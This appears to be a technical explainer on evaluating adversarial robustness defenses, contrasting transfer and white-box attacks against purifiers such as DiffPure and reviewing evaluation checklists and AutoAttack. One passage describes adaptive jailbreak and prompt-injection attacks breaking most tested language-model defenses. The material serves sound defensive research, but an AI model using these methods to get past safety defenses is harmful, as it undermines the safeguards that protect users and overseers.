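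For example, suppose an attacker can change two pixels by a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the classifier makes a mistake when 3a + b exceeds 1.5. An attack on the undefended classifier sets a = b = 1, which makes 3a + b equal 4 and causes a mistake.

Now add a denoiser that subtracts the average of a and b from both changes. It turns a = b = 1 into a = b = 0, so the transferred example fails. For other values, the changes that reach the classifier are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, and the sum becomes

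3(a − b)/2 + (b − a)/2 = a − b

The gradient through the whole defense is positive for a and negative for b. An attacker who follows it reaches a = 1 and b = −1, where the sum is 2 and the classifier makes a mistake. The denoiser blocks the direction that worked on the bare classifier but doesn't block this one.

#### Attackers who do not know about the defense

Athalye and Carlini also broke Pixel Deflection, a defense that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. They used BPDA because this step has no useful gradient, and accuracy again fell to 0% at 4/255. A targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time, even though success required the randomized defense to give the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

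In the same note, Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an attacker unaware of the defense is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined this extremely weak attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against it. Many published defenses already withstood such an attacker, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

A black-box attacker may know what defense a model uses without having its weights. An attacker who knows that the target uses a denoiser, for example, could train their own and craft adversarial examples through it. An evaluation that uses only examples crafted on the undefended classifier provides little evidence of robustness against this attacker, so it is incomplete even as a test of transfer robustness.

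HGD has also become less robust to transferred examples as attacks have improved. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a newer transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 26.4%.

### Random resizing and other input transformations

The team iyswim, led by Cihang Xie, finished second in the competition. Kurakin and colleagues report that its defense resized each image to a random width and height of 310 to 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, and flipped it half the time. The defense then averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 such versions of the image. Its classifier was the same released network used as the baseline, so the rise in average score from 77.3% to 92.4% came from the randomization.

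Xie and his co-authors suspected that iterative attacks fit a perturbation so closely to one network that small changes in size or position would destroy its effect. During the competition, the other teams did not know about the defense's random layers. Xie's team wrote afterwards that even attackers who knew about the layers could not break the defense completely.

In a separate paper, Xie and his co-authors tested three attackers. The first crafted examples on the network without the random layers, the second assumed one fixed size and position, and the third attacked a small set of such combinations at once. The strongest of the three left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Xie and his co-authors considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible.

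If the resized images are square, the competition settings allow 3,794 combinations of size and position, or twice that with flips. An attacker doesn't have to try them all. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, sampling a few new patterns at each step. This reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image all ten times they tested it. The attack on a small fixed set of patterns had failed because its examples fitted those patterns and did not carry over to new ones. It was effectively a transfer attack from a few versions of the defense to the rest.

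Guo and co-authors, in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), tested five ways of altering an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, storing colours with fewer bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation (rebuilding the image from a random selection of its pixels), and image quilting (piecing it together from patches of clean images).

In one of the main settings Guo and his co-authors tested, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation, so the examples again came from the undefended model. The best transformations kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues attacked through the transformations, using BPDA and expectation over transformation, and the strongest defense's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and his co-authors had considered.

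The original tests showed that resizing, compression and quilting disrupt many standard adversarial examples. But the classifier was still vulnerable to perturbations that survive the transformation, and neither paper searched for these in its tests on the undefended model.

### DeepSec

*DEEPSEC* (2019) applied this kind of test to a collection of defenses. Ling and co-authors built a common platform for many published attacks and defenses and used it to rank them. They described their evaluation as non-adaptive and white-box.

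Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that DEEPSEC did not perform a white-box evaluation. The platform crafted examples on an undefended model and replayed them on each defended one. A white-box attack need not be adapted to the defense, but it must run on the defended model. The platform measured transfer from a single undefended source, without any queries to the target.

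It then averaged the results, as the competition had. The average combined different norms as well as different methods, with about 50% of the weight on ℓ∞ attacks, 45% on ℓ2 attacks and 5% on ℓ0 attacks, which limit the number of pixels changed. A score of 60% therefore means that an attacker who picks a norm at random with these odds, and then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time. Carlini points out that no attacker would choose this way. On CIFAR-10, the platform's highest average went to a defense that earlier attacks had shown to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and his co-authors.

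DEEPSEC also skewed its comparison of attacks by replaying only examples that had fooled the undefended model. Against one adversarially trained network, a single-step attack called LLC succeeded on about 52 images and its iterative version, ILLC, on 163. LLC still looked stronger, with a success rate of 39% compared with 16.3% for ILLC, because its rate was calculated over 134 images and ILLC's over 1,000.

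Carlini also found faults in the attacks. On one of the platform's own MNIST models, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while his version reached 66%. When he ran the platform's FGSM code 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so small differences between defenses could easily have been noise. In one set of MNIST results, attackers did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, although a larger budget should never hurt the attacker.

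DEEPSEC's abstract reports that the defenses work against limited types of attacks under restricted settings, but the paper also describes all of them as more or less effective. Carlini replies that most of them had 0% robust accuracy under the best known attacks. He would restrict the paper's conclusions to non-adaptive transfer attacks without queries and disregard its main results except as a study of transferability.

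His objection to the white-box label would apply even if the code had been perfect. The faults in the attacks also weaken the narrow claim, since a poor attack on the source model produces poor examples to transfer.

### When transfer is the whole threat model

Some defenders openly aim to stop only transfer attacks, and they have reasonable arguments. A company can keep its model's weights private and limit how many queries each user can send. Liao and colleagues considered white-box attacks less likely in practice and protection against black-box attacks more desirable. Tramèr and colleagues call white-box security the ideal but regard black-box security as a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models.

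*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) calls the white-box threat model unrealistic. It argues that a decade of research has shown how hard it is to mount a strong attack, which takes expertise in both machine learning and the system under attack. It instead assumes an attacker who transfers adversarial examples from publicly available models.

PubDef is a defense designed for attackers who transfer adversarial examples from public models. Its evaluation covered 24 public models and 11 attack methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, PubDef had 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. It lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images.

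This evidence suits the claim much better than the competition's averages did. The 62% is a score under the strongest attack, and the threat model specifies which sources the attacker may use. A white-box attack that broke PubDef would not refute the claim, because it would fall outside that threat model. PubDef's lead over the adversarially trained model also does not show that PubDef is more robust in general, since adversarial training is meant to resist white-box attackers too.

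The main weakness of a robustness claim based only on transfer attacks is that it depends on which attacks and models exist. Tramèr and colleagues prove a result for Ensemble Adversarial Training that shows this dependence. If a network resists the fixed transfer attacks used in its training, its error under a future transfer attack has an upper limit, provided the new attack is not "much stronger" on average than the old ones. Later attacks were much stronger, and one cut the accuracy of IRv2-adv-ens to 22%. In their April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues write that adversarial training with iterative attacks had become the leading approach for both black-box and white-box robustness.

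PubDef's advantage three years later challenges that last judgement, at least for attackers who use public models. But its 62% is an upper bound even within its own threat model, because a new attack method or public model could lower it. The claim also stops applying if the weights leak or the attacker can query the model. Papernot and his co-authors had already trained a useful source model using only the labels a target returned.

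Whether transfer robustness is enough therefore depends on how the model is deployed. It may be useful for a service whose owner can protect the weights, restrict queries and keep testing against new attacks, but it offers little protection for a model that anyone can download, as the competition's baseline showed.

### Language-model defenses tested on old attacks

Nasr, Carlini and co-authors criticise a similar habit in research on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They examined defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes. Designers often test such defenses on a fixed set of known attack prompts, or with weak automated attacks that aren't adapted to the defense. A fixed set has the same limitation as images crafted on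 an undefended classifier, because the prompts were written without considering the new defense.

The researchers adapted their attacks to 12 recent defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

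## Purification and randomized defenses

Athalye and Carlini broke the HGD denoiser with ordinary PGD because they could run the attack through the whole defense. Some purification defenses make this much harder. They rebuild each image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, before classifying it. Rebuilding can take a hundred steps or more, and an exact gradient has to pass back through all of them. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Transferred examples are an especially useful check here because white-box attacks are so easy to get wrong.

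### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model to estimate how likely each pixel value is, given the values before it. It goes through the image in order, replacing each value with the most likely one in a small range around the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each choice depends on earlier ones, so an exact gradient would have to pass through a very long chain of steps. The PixelDefend paper argued that this ruled out an attack on the whole defense, and claimed 46% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, with the purifier's slope approximated as 1, and reduced accuracy to 9%. The approximation suited PixelDefend because its output always stays close to its input.

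Defense-GAN replaces the image entirely. Its generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the defense searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

before classifying G(z) instead of x. BPDA left 55% accuracy on MNIST, but Athalye and colleagues caution that a perfect version of the defense would have fallen to 0%. The 55% is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since it depends on errors in the search that a better attack might allow for.

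### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced these older generators with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise a little at a time. Their defense, DiffPure, has three stages:

1. **Add noise.** The defense shrinks the input x slightly and adds random noise n, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. A setting t\* between 0 and 1 controls the amount of noise, and a higher t\* means a smaller α.
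2. **Denoise.** A trained network estimates which direction would make the noisy image more realistic. The defense moves a small distance that way, adds a little fresh noise and repeats until it reaches a clean image.
3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images less alike. The theorem does not establish how alike they are at the t\* the defense uses, and t\* can't be very large, because too much noise also erases the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues chose a t\* of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

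A rough calculation shows why noise alone isn't enough to mask an adversarial perturbation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a noise schedule in which α is about 0.90 at the CIFAR-10 setting. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise in each pixel then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. This is more than five times the size of the perturbation, which is 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 and becomes about 0.06 here. But in a linear model with n weights of size m, the perturbation's effects add up to 0.06mn, as they do for FGSM, while random noise mostly cancels out and contributes around 0.32m√n. With 3,072 inputs, the perturbation's total effect is about ten times that of the noise, so the denoiser still has to remove much of the perturbation.

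### The designers' white-box attack

The normal way to calculate a gradient is to store the result of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes, while DiffPure takes around 100 on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues avoided this growth with the adjoint method, which starts from the finished image and solves a second equation backwards. It reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them.

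The reconstruction is exact in theory but not on a computer. Suppose a process shrinks a number by 10% at each step, and the backward calculation reverses each step by increasing the number by 10%. Each step recovers only 0.9 × 1.1 = 99% of the earlier value, so after 20 steps the result is 18% too small. Real solvers are more accurate, but such errors can still give an attacker the gradient of a path that the image never took. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that their gradient would match the true one only if the solver's error was small.

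They ran AutoAttack with these gradients, averaging each over 20 random draws. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier. When the attack used BPDA instead of the adjoint method, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.40%.

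### A transfer attack with four times the budget

The first warning came from transferred examples. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, tested 23 transfer attacks on nine ImageNet defenses and concluded that DiffPure "provides a false sense of security". The group repeated the finding in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), which calls DiffPure surprisingly vulnerable to black-box attacks. These were some of the results at ε = 16/255, converted from success rates:

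| Transfer attack | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| PGD | 86.9% |
| CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations | 38.0% |
| RFA, which uses an adversarially trained source | 30.6% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the successful perturbations as within "the claimed norm bounds". That is wrong for ImageNet, where DiffPure's designers claimed robustness only up to 4/255. They used 16/255 in one experiment, on a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. At 16/255, the transfer attacks had four times the perturbation budget of the white-box attack, and neither version of the study includes a white-box attack on DiffPure at that budget. The comparison was between two threat models, so it can't count as a reversal. The 2023 paper also has results at 8/255, but not for DiffPure.

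The same paper notes that RFA's budget was twice the one used to train two adversarially trained networks. It also notes that its scores for PubDef aren't comparable with the published ones, because it attacked at 16/255 instead of 4/255. It should have included a similar caveat for DiffPure but didn't.

The type of perturbation does matter. PGD and RFA had equal budgets, yet the gap between them was 56 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure's noise helps remove fine, grainy changes but leaves smooth, larger-scale ones intact. They found the opposite pattern with NRP, a purifier trained on smooth perturbations. CDA fooled it on only 3.9% of images, while a momentum-based attack fooled it on 93.3%. An evaluator who tried only PGD would have missed DiffPure's weakness at this budget.

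### Better gradients and much lower scores

Lee and Kim gave DiffPure the white-box test it needed. They replaced the full denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which made it short enough for an ordinary gradient calculation. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Slope of 1 | 81.45% |
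| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD | Shortened process | 46.84% |

Both PGD attacks averaged over random draws, so the 27.5-point difference between them comes from the gradient. Crafting examples on a shortened purifier and submitting them to the full one is in effect a transfer attack from a near-copy, similar to Carlini's attack on Sabre without Sabre's rounding step. The budget was the same in this comparison, so the reversal is real, unlike the one at 16/255.

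The reversal more likely happened because the adjoint method computed DiffPure's gradient inaccurately than because DiffPure had no useful gradient. The stronger attack also followed a gradient, taken through a shorter version of the same denoising process. *ADBM* (2024) calls the adjoint attack flawed, but it also criticises Lee and Kim's attack for not using the full gradient, so even 46.84% may be too high.

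BPDA did badly for a different reason. It assumes that a purifier is close to the identity function. That approximation worked against PixelDefend, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images. In its transfer tests, BPDA left only 18.2% accuracy on a classifier behind a simple Gaussian filter but 84.2% on the same classifier behind DiffPure, PixelDefend's successor.

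BPDA can even fail to distinguish a bad design from a better one. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the denoising back towards the input so that the picture keeps its content. Lee and Kim tested it without this guidance and with two versions of it:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with the shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Towards similar pixel values | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
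| Towards similar image structure | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved clean accuracy but removed most of the robustness, presumably because steering towards an adversarial input also brings back the perturbation. The stronger attack reveals this loss, which BPDA does not detect.

#### A reversal at the original budget

Lee and Kim's re-evaluation made less difference on ImageNet. They measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at 4/255, compared with the 40.93% its designers had reported with the same kind of classifier. A 2026 transfer result suggests that both figures are too high. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examples crafted through a three-step diffusion purifier left DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at 36.4% accuracy.

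The three scores look similar, but they come from different images. The 2026 study used only images that all the systems it compared had first classified correctly. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without one gives a fairer comparison:

| Attack on DiffPure, ε = 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with the adjoint method | 67.8% | 40.9% | 60% |
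| Lee and Kim's PGD | 71.5% | 38.7% | 54% |
| Transfer from a three-step purifier | 95.2% | 36.4% | 38% |

The budget, type of classifier and defense now match, though the images still differ. Images that every system gets right are probably harder to attack than average, which would make the transfer attack's lead more impressive. The comparison isn't exact enough to measure the error in the 2023 white-box score, but it is good evidence that a stronger attack exists.

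More recent purifiers did no better as a group. The same transferred examples fooled two defenses published in 2025, DCDefense on 69.6% of images and SSNI on 91.2%.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

Purifiers belong to a wider group of defenses that do extra computation on each input after training. Some clean the image, while others adjust its internal representation or the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested defenses from this group in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None of them was significantly more robust than the same classifier without the adaptation, and some were less robust.

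One of their attacks took adversarial examples made on the static model and submitted them to the adaptive defense. This test takes little compute, and to pass it the defense must classify more of these examples correctly than the static model does. Suppose a static classifier has 54% robust accuracy and its designers report 58% after adding the adaptation. The attacker already has examples that fool the static model on 46% of images. If the adaptation corrects none of them, the true robust accuracy is at most 54%, even if a white-box attack on the whole defense gives a higher figure. If it corrects some, the evaluator still has to find out whether a new attack could avoid the correction.

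SODEF shows why such a check is useful. It processes an image's features with a differential equation designed to move them towards a stable point that the classifier will label correctly. Lee and Kim measured 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack for the classifier without SODEF, and 57.76% with it when the attack used the adjoint method to compute the gradient. When they calculated the gradient directly, accuracy with SODEF fell to 49.28%, which is lower than without it.

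Lee and Kim found the same pattern when they put diffusion purification in front of adversarially trained classifiers, a combination that Nie and colleagues had reported improved robustness. Under Lee and Kim's attack on CIFAR-10, one classifier had 69.03% accuracy by itself, 58.24% with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. A weaker classifier's accuracy fell from 55.32% to 51.52% with purification. Purification changes the classifier's input, so it can interfere with the robustness the classifier learned in training.

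### How much of the protection comes from randomness

Nie and colleagues also tried a version of DiffPure that adds random noise at the start but then denoises without further randomness. Its robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version. They suggested that this version was easier to attack because it had less randomness.

Later results make this explanation look doubtful. Lee and Kim compared a random denoiser, DDPM, with a deterministic one, DDIM. With 100 noising steps, DDPM kept 44.77% accuracy and DDIM kept 37.15% under the strongest attack they tried on each. With 200 steps, DDIM was slightly ahead, at 51.29% to 50.43%. The settings differed from those in the original study, but the 31-point advantage found there shrank to less than 8 points in the first case and disappeared in the second. Much of the original gap may have come from randomness making the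 attack fail. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes that the randomness of diffusion purifiers has raised concerns about gradient masking.

Randomness also changes the usual ranking of attacks. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack was stronger than PGD, leaving 63.38% accuracy compared with 66.01%. Against DiffPure, PGD averaged over random draws was stronger than AutoAttack by almost 17 points. Testing every defense with AutoAttack would therefore rank DiffPure just above the adversarially trained network, even though DiffPure's lowest measured accuracy is 16.5 points below that network's.

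#### One pass or many

A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. A randomized one may be right on one pass and wrong on the next, so "robust accuracy" needs an additional rule. Let q be the chance that the defense misclassifies a particular adversarial image on a single pass. If the passes are independent and the defense has two classes, the chance that the image counts as correctly classified is:

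| Scoring rule | q = 2% | q = 20% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one pass | 98% | 80% | 40% |
| Correct by majority vote of 11 passes | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| Correct on all 10 passes | 82% | 11% | 0% |

The right rule for scoring a randomized defense depends on the system. Scoring a single pass gives the average chance of success for an attacker who can try only once. A majority vote is right if the deployed defense itself votes. Requiring every pass to be correct suits a system where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and a single failure causes harm. Athalye and colleagues set a much higher bar for the attacker in their test of random resizing, counting an attack as successful only if the defense was wrong on all ten passes.

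Mixing these rules can make a transfer attack look stronger than a white-box attack when it isn't, or hide a case where it is. Suppose the two attacks produce equally good images, each with a q = 20% chance of being misclassified on any pass. If the evaluator scores the white-box images on one pass but requires ten correct passes for the transferred ones, accuracy appears to be 80% under the white-box attack and 11% under transfer, even though nothing is wrong with the gradient.

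The per-example worst case has a similar problem. An evaluator can safely run 20 attacks on a fixed classifier and count an image as robust only if all of them fail, but on a randomized classifier, each additional attack is another chance for a random mistake to count as a success. If the defense misclassifies each unaltered image on 5% of passes, 20 attacks that change nothing will appear to break about 64% of images (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best example for each image on one set of passes, then scoring it on new ones. Running unaltered images through the same procedure shows how many failures are due to chance.

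Voting doesn't necessarily make a purifier more robust. Lee and Kim combined the answers from up to 40 purification runs. With 200 noising steps, this raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points but left robust accuracy about the same. A vote can correct occasional random mistakes, but an attack that averages over random draws searches for images that fool the defense on most draws.

### Why query attacks also struggle

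Query attacks don't need gradients, so they are an alternative when gradients are unreliable. One worked well against k-Winners-Take-All, but randomness can make query attacks unreliable too. Lee and Kim ran Square Attack on their own purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times. Accuracy was 89.38%, compared with 90.16% on unaltered images. PGD averaged over random draws reduced it to 55.82%. If this white-box attack had been faulty and left accuracy at 80%, Square Attack wouldn't have exposed the error.

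Square Attack tries random changes to an image and keeps each one that moves the model's loss in the right direction. Suppose a change improves the attacker's objective by 0.01, but the defense's randomness gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the attacker recognises the improvement only 53% of the time. Noise can also make an image score better than it should, causing the attack to reject later images that are actually better.

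Averaging helps but takes a lot of computation. The attacker needs about 800 passes for each of the two images to make the improvement of 0.01 twice as large as the noise in the comparison. With 100 denoising steps per pass, judging one proposed change takes about 160,000 runs of the denoising network, and an attack may need to judge thousands of changes.

In a transfer attack, the target's randomness matters only when the evaluator scores the finished images. The attacker crafts those images on a source model they control, so they can shorten its denoising process or average its gradients. The source needs its own purifier, however, because examples crafted on the classifier alone hardly affected DiffPure in the 2026 ImageNet tests.

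Lee and Kim's tests with different denoisers suggest how sensitive such a check can be. They attacked DDPM and DDIM purifiers, each with gradients from its own type of denoiser and from the other type:

| Target | Noising steps | Accuracy, own type of denoiser | Accuracy, other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 100 | 44.77% | 46.68% |
| DDIM | 100 | 37.15% | 40.51% |
| DDPM | 200 | 50.43% | 52.15% |
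| DDIM | 200 | 51.29% | 53.63% |

The target's own type of denoiser always gave the stronger attack, as expected when the gradients work, but never by more than 3.4 points. If a white-box attack on one of these purifiers had overstated accuracy by 4 points, the transfer attack would therefore have been stronger. The adjoint method's error on DiffPure was nearly seven times as large as that 4-point error.

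## What checklists and benchmark rules now require

Researchers have recommended comparing black-box and white-box attacks since 2018. Their advice has grown more detailed, but the main checklist sets no minimum strength for transfer attacks, and the standard automated tool does not run them.

### Five warning signs from 2018

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each has turned up in at least one of the defenses or examples described so far:

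| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | Sabre, where one FGSM step did more damage than 100 steps of PGD |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Thermometer encoding, with 67% accuracy under transfer and 80% under the white-box attack |
| An attack with no budget fails on some images | A ballot classifier with 100% accuracy at ε = 255/255 |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | The staircase classifier, where one random point in six succeeds |
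| A larger budget does not help the attacker | The Bayesian network of Bender and co-authors, with 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 73.0% at ε = 0.07 |

Four of the signs rest on the same argument as the reversal. An iterative attacker can take one large step, a white-box attacker can submit transferred images, an attacker with gradients can also sample at random, and an attacker with a large budget can use only part of it. If the attacker with more options does worse, their attack was not the strongest available. The test without a budget needs no second attack for comparison, because an attacker who may replace the whole image should always succeed.

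Athalye and colleagues suggested at least 100,000 points per image for the random search. They also noted that Mądry and his co-authors had tested for all five signs on their adversarially trained network, which they believed did not obfuscate its gradients.

A defense can pass some of these tests and still not be robust. Mustafa and co-authors' network passed three, including the comparison with transfer attacks, but *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's (2020) documentation of their evaluation tool, lists the network's robust accuracy as 0.28%.

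### The 2019 checklist

Carlini (2018) wrote up the advice from his conference talk that year in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. The page is now marked as out of date and directs readers to the longer checklist that he and eight others released in 2019.

In that checklist, Carlini and colleagues sorted 25 items into three groups. Nine concern severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim completely. Another nine concern common pitfalls, which can hide the weakness of a defense but don't apply to every kind of defense. The other seven are for special cases. Black-box and random attacks appear in all three groups:

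| Group | Item | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | Verify that adaptive attacks perform better than any other | Compare success image by image, and try some combination of black-box, transfer and random-noise attacks |
| Common pitfalls | Try a gradient-free attack and one that sees only labels | The gradient-free attack succeeds less often than gradient-based attacks |
| Common pitfalls | Perform a transfer attack with a similar substitute model | The source resembles the target, the examples fool it with high confidence, and they succeed less often than white-box attacks |
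| Special cases | Attack with random noise | At least 10,000 draws per image succeed less often than white-box attacks |

#### Why the same comparison appears twice

The item under severe flaws is about how the attacks rank. For any defense, the reported robust accuracy is too high if any other attack does better than the adaptive attack, including a query attack, a transfer attack or an old white-box attack with default settings.

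The item under common pitfalls covers one way to get such a result. An evaluator may have no suitable source model for a transfer test, or may already have a query attack that works well. Omitting the test leaves a gap in the evidence that other attacks may partly fill, while an unexplained reversal is a severe flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't explain why they put the transfer test in the middle group, but this difference would justify it.

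Under severe flaws, "some combination" of black-box, transfer and random-noise attacks could mean all three, or just a query attack and random noise with no transfer test. In their longer explanation of this item, Carlini and colleagues discuss only gradient-free attacks. They explain transfer separately under the common pitfalls, where they write that it is particularly successful against defenses that rely on gradient masking. They add that a defense that does not stop transferred examples is probably not strong.

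The item on transfer also has a weakness. Its last check requires the transfer attack to succeed less often than the white-box attack, which is easiest to achieve with a poor transfer attack. PGD examples from an ordinary network hardly ever fool an adversarially trained one, so they would pass the check with almost any white-box attack. The requirements for a similar source model and high confidence are meant to prevent this, but the checklist sets no minimum success rate on either the source or the target.

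Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack algorithm by running it on defenses that others have already broken, or on models built to be weak, and verifying that it succeeds. This test would suit transfer attacks just as well, since even a familiar algorithm can fail when the source model is a poor match for the target.

#### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The first item on the checklist is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They write that some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. Their example of such a strong defense is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which had done well on the shorter list from 2018.

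Severe flaws can ruin an evaluation, but departing from a checklist item is not necessarily a flaw. The items are mainly a record of past mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included each one because they knew of several faulty evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed. A researcher may have a good reason to depart from an item, and they suggest explaining it. For example, someone with a mathematical certificate for every test image does not need a transfer test to support the certified claim.

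A reviewer can therefore use the checklist to ask why a paper has no transfer test, or why its transfer test beat its adaptive attack. Satisfying every item still doesn't show that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues thought independent re-evaluation would remain valuable even if every defense paper followed all their advice. They counted about one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

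Outsiders can test a defense only if they have the model. Athalye and his co-authors spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defenses than attacking them. The checklist therefore ranks releasing code and trained weights among its most important requirements, and calls for a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a given input. That script is all someone needs to test the defense on transferred images.

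#### Changes since 2019

Carlini and colleagues called the checklist a living document and expected the most common flaws to change. The widely circulated version is dated 18 February 2019. The version in the project's public repository has the same items on transfer but adds checks that iterative attacks run enough steps to converge, keep the best result from several random starts, and reach a loss that changes little when the number of steps doubles.

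Tramèr and colleagues credited such guidelines with a clear improvement in evaluation practice. Adaptive attacks appeared in almost no defense papers in 2017, in about a third in 2018 and in nearly all by 2020. After breaking thirteen defenses whose papers had included adaptive attacks, they added six recurring lessons of their own:

1. Attack the full defense, or something close to it.
2. Find the parts of the defense that matter most and target those.
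3. Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler.
4. Make sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack.
5. Try different methods of optimizing that loss.
6. Use a strong adaptive attack for any adversarial training.

The six lessons don't include a comparison with transfer attacks. The fifth does cover black-box methods, but Tramèr and colleagues recommend them for carrying out the main attack when the loss is hard to differentiate, whereas the 2019 checklist includes them to check whether the main attack has failed. An evaluator who follows both first builds a stronger adaptive attack, then checks it against other attacks.

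### What AutoAttack automates

Many researchers now begin with AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Its standard version runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | Setting | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Untargeted, no restarts | Gradients of the target |
| APGD with DLR loss | Nine target classes per image | Gradients of the target |
| FAB | Nine target classes per image | Gradients of the target |
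| Square Attack | 5,000 queries per image | Scores from the target |

APGD is PGD with a step size that shrinks according to how the loss is changing. Using two losses makes the attack less likely to fail if one of them saturates. FAB looks for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss. In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced untargeted FAB and untargeted APGD-DLR with targeted versions, which were faster, more accurate and better suited to datasets with many classes.

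Square Attack tries random changes, each covering a square of the image and as large as the budget allows. Because the attack uses no gradients, it can succeed against a deterministic model whose gradients are zero or misleading, as it did against one version of k-Winners-Take-All.

#### Why there is no transfer attack

AutoAttack can run Square Attack on any classifier with the same settings, but a transfer attack needs a source model. The user gives AutoAttack a norm, a budget and a function that returns the target's logits. It has no access to training data or a second network, and it could not choose a good source model from the target's logits alone.

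A built-in transfer attack would conflict with Croce and Hein's aim of fixing every setting in advance, though they don't give this as their reason for leaving one out. The best source model depends on the dataset, the budget, and whether the defense changes the weights or cleans the image. A fixed source would work well against some defenses and hardly at all against others, so scores would be hard to compare. Evaluators who use AutoAttack therefore have to run any transfer test separately.

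#### Reading the result of Square Attack

In its default mode, AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another. Square Attack runs last, only on the images that all three gradient attacks failed to break. If the gradients are sound, it should break very few of them.

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Among other things, it warns if the target's output varies between identical runs, if the target's gradients are zero, or if Square Attack lowers accuracy clearly below the level the gradient attacks reached. The Square Attack check works like a test for a reversal, but uses a query attack instead of a transfer attack.

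Default mode doesn't show how many images Square Attack would have broken by itself. The evaluator needs individual mode, which runs every attack on the full test set and keeps the adversarial examples from each. The evaluator can then include these in the same image-by-image comparison as the transferred examples.

#### Randomized defenses

For a randomized defense, the documentation recommends another version of AutoAttack. It runs the two APGD attacks, each with 20 random draws per gradient, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack.

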